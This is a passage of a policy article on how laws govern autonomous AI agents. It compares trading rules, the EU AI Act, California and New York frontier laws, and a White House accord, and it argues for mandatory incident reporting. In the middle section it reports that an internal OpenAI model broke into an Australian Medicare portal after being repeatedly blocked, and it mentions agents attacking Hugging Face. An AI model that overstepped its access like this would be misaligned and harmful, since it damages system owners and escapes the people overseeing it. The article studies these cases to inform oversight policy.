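The SEC has said less about agents that trade for the public. Robinhood classifies connected agents as third-party tools and states that it does not control, supervise or audit them. On 23 June, seven House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about such products and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether the agency had required funding limits, order-size limits or trade approval, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. A blogger had found no public reply by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026).

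Under the market access rule, a broker is already responsible for its filters, even if it disclaims the agent. It is less clear who must make sure that an agent's trades suit the customer. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, but withdrew it in June 2025 along with its plan to extend Regulation SCI.

The risk controls that the CFTC requires at futures exchanges also apply to an AI agent's orders. In May 2026, the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, said it might propose rules on the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated firms (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*).

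In the EU, an investment firm whose agent decides on orders must meet the existing rules for trading algorithms, including the kill switch and the cap on repeated trades. These rules do not directly bind a private investor who connects an agent to a personal account. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has said it will rely on its existing rules and does not plan special ones for AI.

### Laws written for AI

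The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating individual actions, but only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that a person can oversee them, override their output and stop them with a button or something similar. That person must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. This tendency is a problem, given how rarely Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands.

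Article 14 also contains a two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from a face or other physical feature, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for police and border work. An online shop's refund agent would probably not be high-risk, so Article 14 would not require a stop button or a second person for it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. Most now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

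California's frontier-model law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. Both laws address the risk that a model could help cause a disaster, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company that only uses someone else's model to run an agent has no developer duties under either law.

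Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is the broadest of these documents but has the least legal force, because companies don't have to follow it. It advises them to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, require human approval at important steps, test agents and release them gradually, and monitor them afterwards.

| Rule | Control points it reaches | Whom it binds | When it applies |
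|---|---|---|---|
| US market access rule | Permission, pre-release check, automatic halt | Broker-dealers with market access | Since 2011 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Pre-release check, plus a stop control for a person | Providers and business users of listed systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Pre-release check on the model, but not on its actions | Developers of the largest models | Since January 2026 |
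| New York's RAISE Act | Pre-release check on the model, but not on its actions | Developers of the largest models | From January 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Permission, pre-release check, staged rollout, plus monitoring | Nobody | Published January 2026 |

A model can pass every test before release and still do harm later because a company gave it the wrong permissions. The state laws therefore apply too early to prevent errors such as a refund agent misreading a policy in its third month of use.

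### How binding is the White House accord?

The US government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The government did not publish the testing framework behind the order, and a group of advocates asked it to do so in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

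On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to four layers of oversight:

- internal controls on their models, including controls to keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
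- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer addresses the right danger, but the accord doesn't specify which controls to use. A company could comply with a hard cap on an agent's actions or with a written instruction telling the agent to behave well. The accord also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. One company's auditor might try to break its controls while another's only reads the documentation. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which could reduce these differences.

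Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. By contrast, the SEC's market access rule binds every broker with market access, including those that opposed it, and SEC examiners can inspect their controls. The SEC penalised Merrill Lynch under that rule for setting its limits too high. A company that set equally ineffective limits on its AI agents would face no penalty under the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign, so his company is not even morally bound by the accord.

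Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is a little too dismissive, because a public promise can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about what they do. The accord also leaves room for binding rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*).

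Federal policy could also weaken the existing binding rules. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress would have to enact it, and if it did so without a federal replacement, the reporting duties in California and New York could disappear.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

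In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model researching medical spending in Australia tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a public website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance programme, and found a way to make the server run the model's instructions without a password. This account comes from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

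The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way round, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Halting the agent after several blocked attempts might have prevented this, but no AI law required it.

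The damage was small, and officials classed the impact as "low". The case matters more for how long it took people to find out.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
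| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Albanese counted the 84 days before notification from 18 June, the US date of the breach. He called the delay "way too long" and said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

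OpenAI has said it found the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). An unfinished investigation is a poor reason to stay silent while the victim still has an open security hole. Services Australia could have started looking if OpenAI had sent it one sentence naming the portal.

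The government also lost time. OpenAI emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and the portal stayed online for more than five and a half days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

### Would a legal deadline have helped?

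If OpenAI had known about the breach on 12 August, the AI laws' deadlines would have fallen well before 10 September. But most of these laws probably would not have covered the incident.

| Rule | Deadline after the company learns of an incident | Date in this case | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | Not yet in force, and the harm was probably too small |
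| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 27 August | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 15 days, or less for deaths and major infrastructure failures | 27 August | No |

California's law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a website and reads file names meets neither test. New York's definition is similar.

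The EU's duty for high-risk systems would not have applied because the model was doing research, outside the EU and before the duty's start date. The closest fit is a separate requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It is debatable whether an internal model's low-impact breach of an Australian website counts as serious.

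Even a perfect reporting law would have left most of the delay, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach. A 15-day deadline starting then would have let it report as late as day 69. To make companies notice breaches sooner, a law would have to require them to monitor their agents while the agents are running. EU trading firms already have such a duty.

These laws also require reports to regulators, so the victim may not be told. California reports go to the state's emergency services office, and EU reports go to the bloc's AI Office or to national authorities. A regulator could pass the warning on, but that would take time. Ordinary data-breach laws do not solve this problem, because they usually protect personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that its agent had accessed any.

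OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September. Under it, the company has six business days to publish incidents that need no investigation and 12 to publish those that need a minor one. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". It makes sense to withhold technical details while a security hole is open, since publishing them would help attackers. But the owner of the hacked system should hear about the incident before the public does, and the framework's deadlines for publication do not guarantee that.

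### Gaps outside finance

Suppose three companies each run an agent that malfunctions overnight. One agent buys $50 million of shares, one emails 200,000 strangers, and one deletes 30,000 customer files. The first company's broker must have a limit that blocks orders beyond a set total, but none of the AI laws above requires an equivalent limit on emails or deletions.

Privacy and consumer laws may punish those companies afterwards, which gives them a reason to be careful. But a company can underestimate the risk, as Knight did. The market access rule requires a broker to have working limits before anything goes wrong.

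The AI laws also do not generally require companies to release an agent in stages, give it an identifier that outsiders can trace, or be able to reverse what it did. The EU's requirement for a stop control applies only to high-risk uses. Email providers and file-storage services may set their own limits on agents, but they have no general duty to.

Agents outside finance have no broker to filter their actions. A legislator could instead place the duty on the business that gives an agent its passwords, since that business decides which systems the agent can reach. The business could choose its own limits as long as it recorded its reasons.

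### Act now or wait?

Foster and Sherman argue for early action because agents trained on similar data could trade in the same direction, and because brokers disclaim responsibility for what the agents do. They asked the SEC whether it has enough authority or needs new legislation. The Australian government plans an AI safety law for 2027, although a September briefing to its minister said the portal breach had no regulatory implications.

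The heads of the main US financial regulators are more cautious about new rules. SEC chairman Paul Atkins argues that existing law already covers misconduct "regardless of the medium". In March 2026 he warned against answering every new technology with prescriptive mandates, though he was talking mainly about what companies should disclose to investors (Mondaq, *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*). CFTC chairman Michael Selig told senators at his confirmation hearing that he favours "the minimum effective dose of regulation" (Mondaq, *Michael Selig Confirmed As CFTC Chairman*).

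Industry participants at a CFTC session took a middle position, accepting that trading by autonomous agents requires updated safeguards, John Lothian News reported. One proposal was formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. This could work for the program that enforces a spending limit, but would be much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can write a full specification of how it should behave.

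The best argument for waiting is that regulators don't yet know which limits work. The products are new, and Parkiet noted that nobody had compared the returns of agent-run accounts with others. A legislature that capped the number of emails an agent may send would probably choose the wrong number. Detailed rules can also fail for lack of support, as the CFTC's Regulation AT did.

That argument is much weaker against a duty to report. The SEC knew about unchecked orders before it wrote its market access rule. Outside finance, regulators depend largely on what AI companies choose to disclose. Australia learned about its own portal only because OpenAI searched its old records and sent an email. Anyone who wants to wait for better evidence therefore has good reason to support mandatory reporting of smaller incidents, including those in which nobody was hurt.
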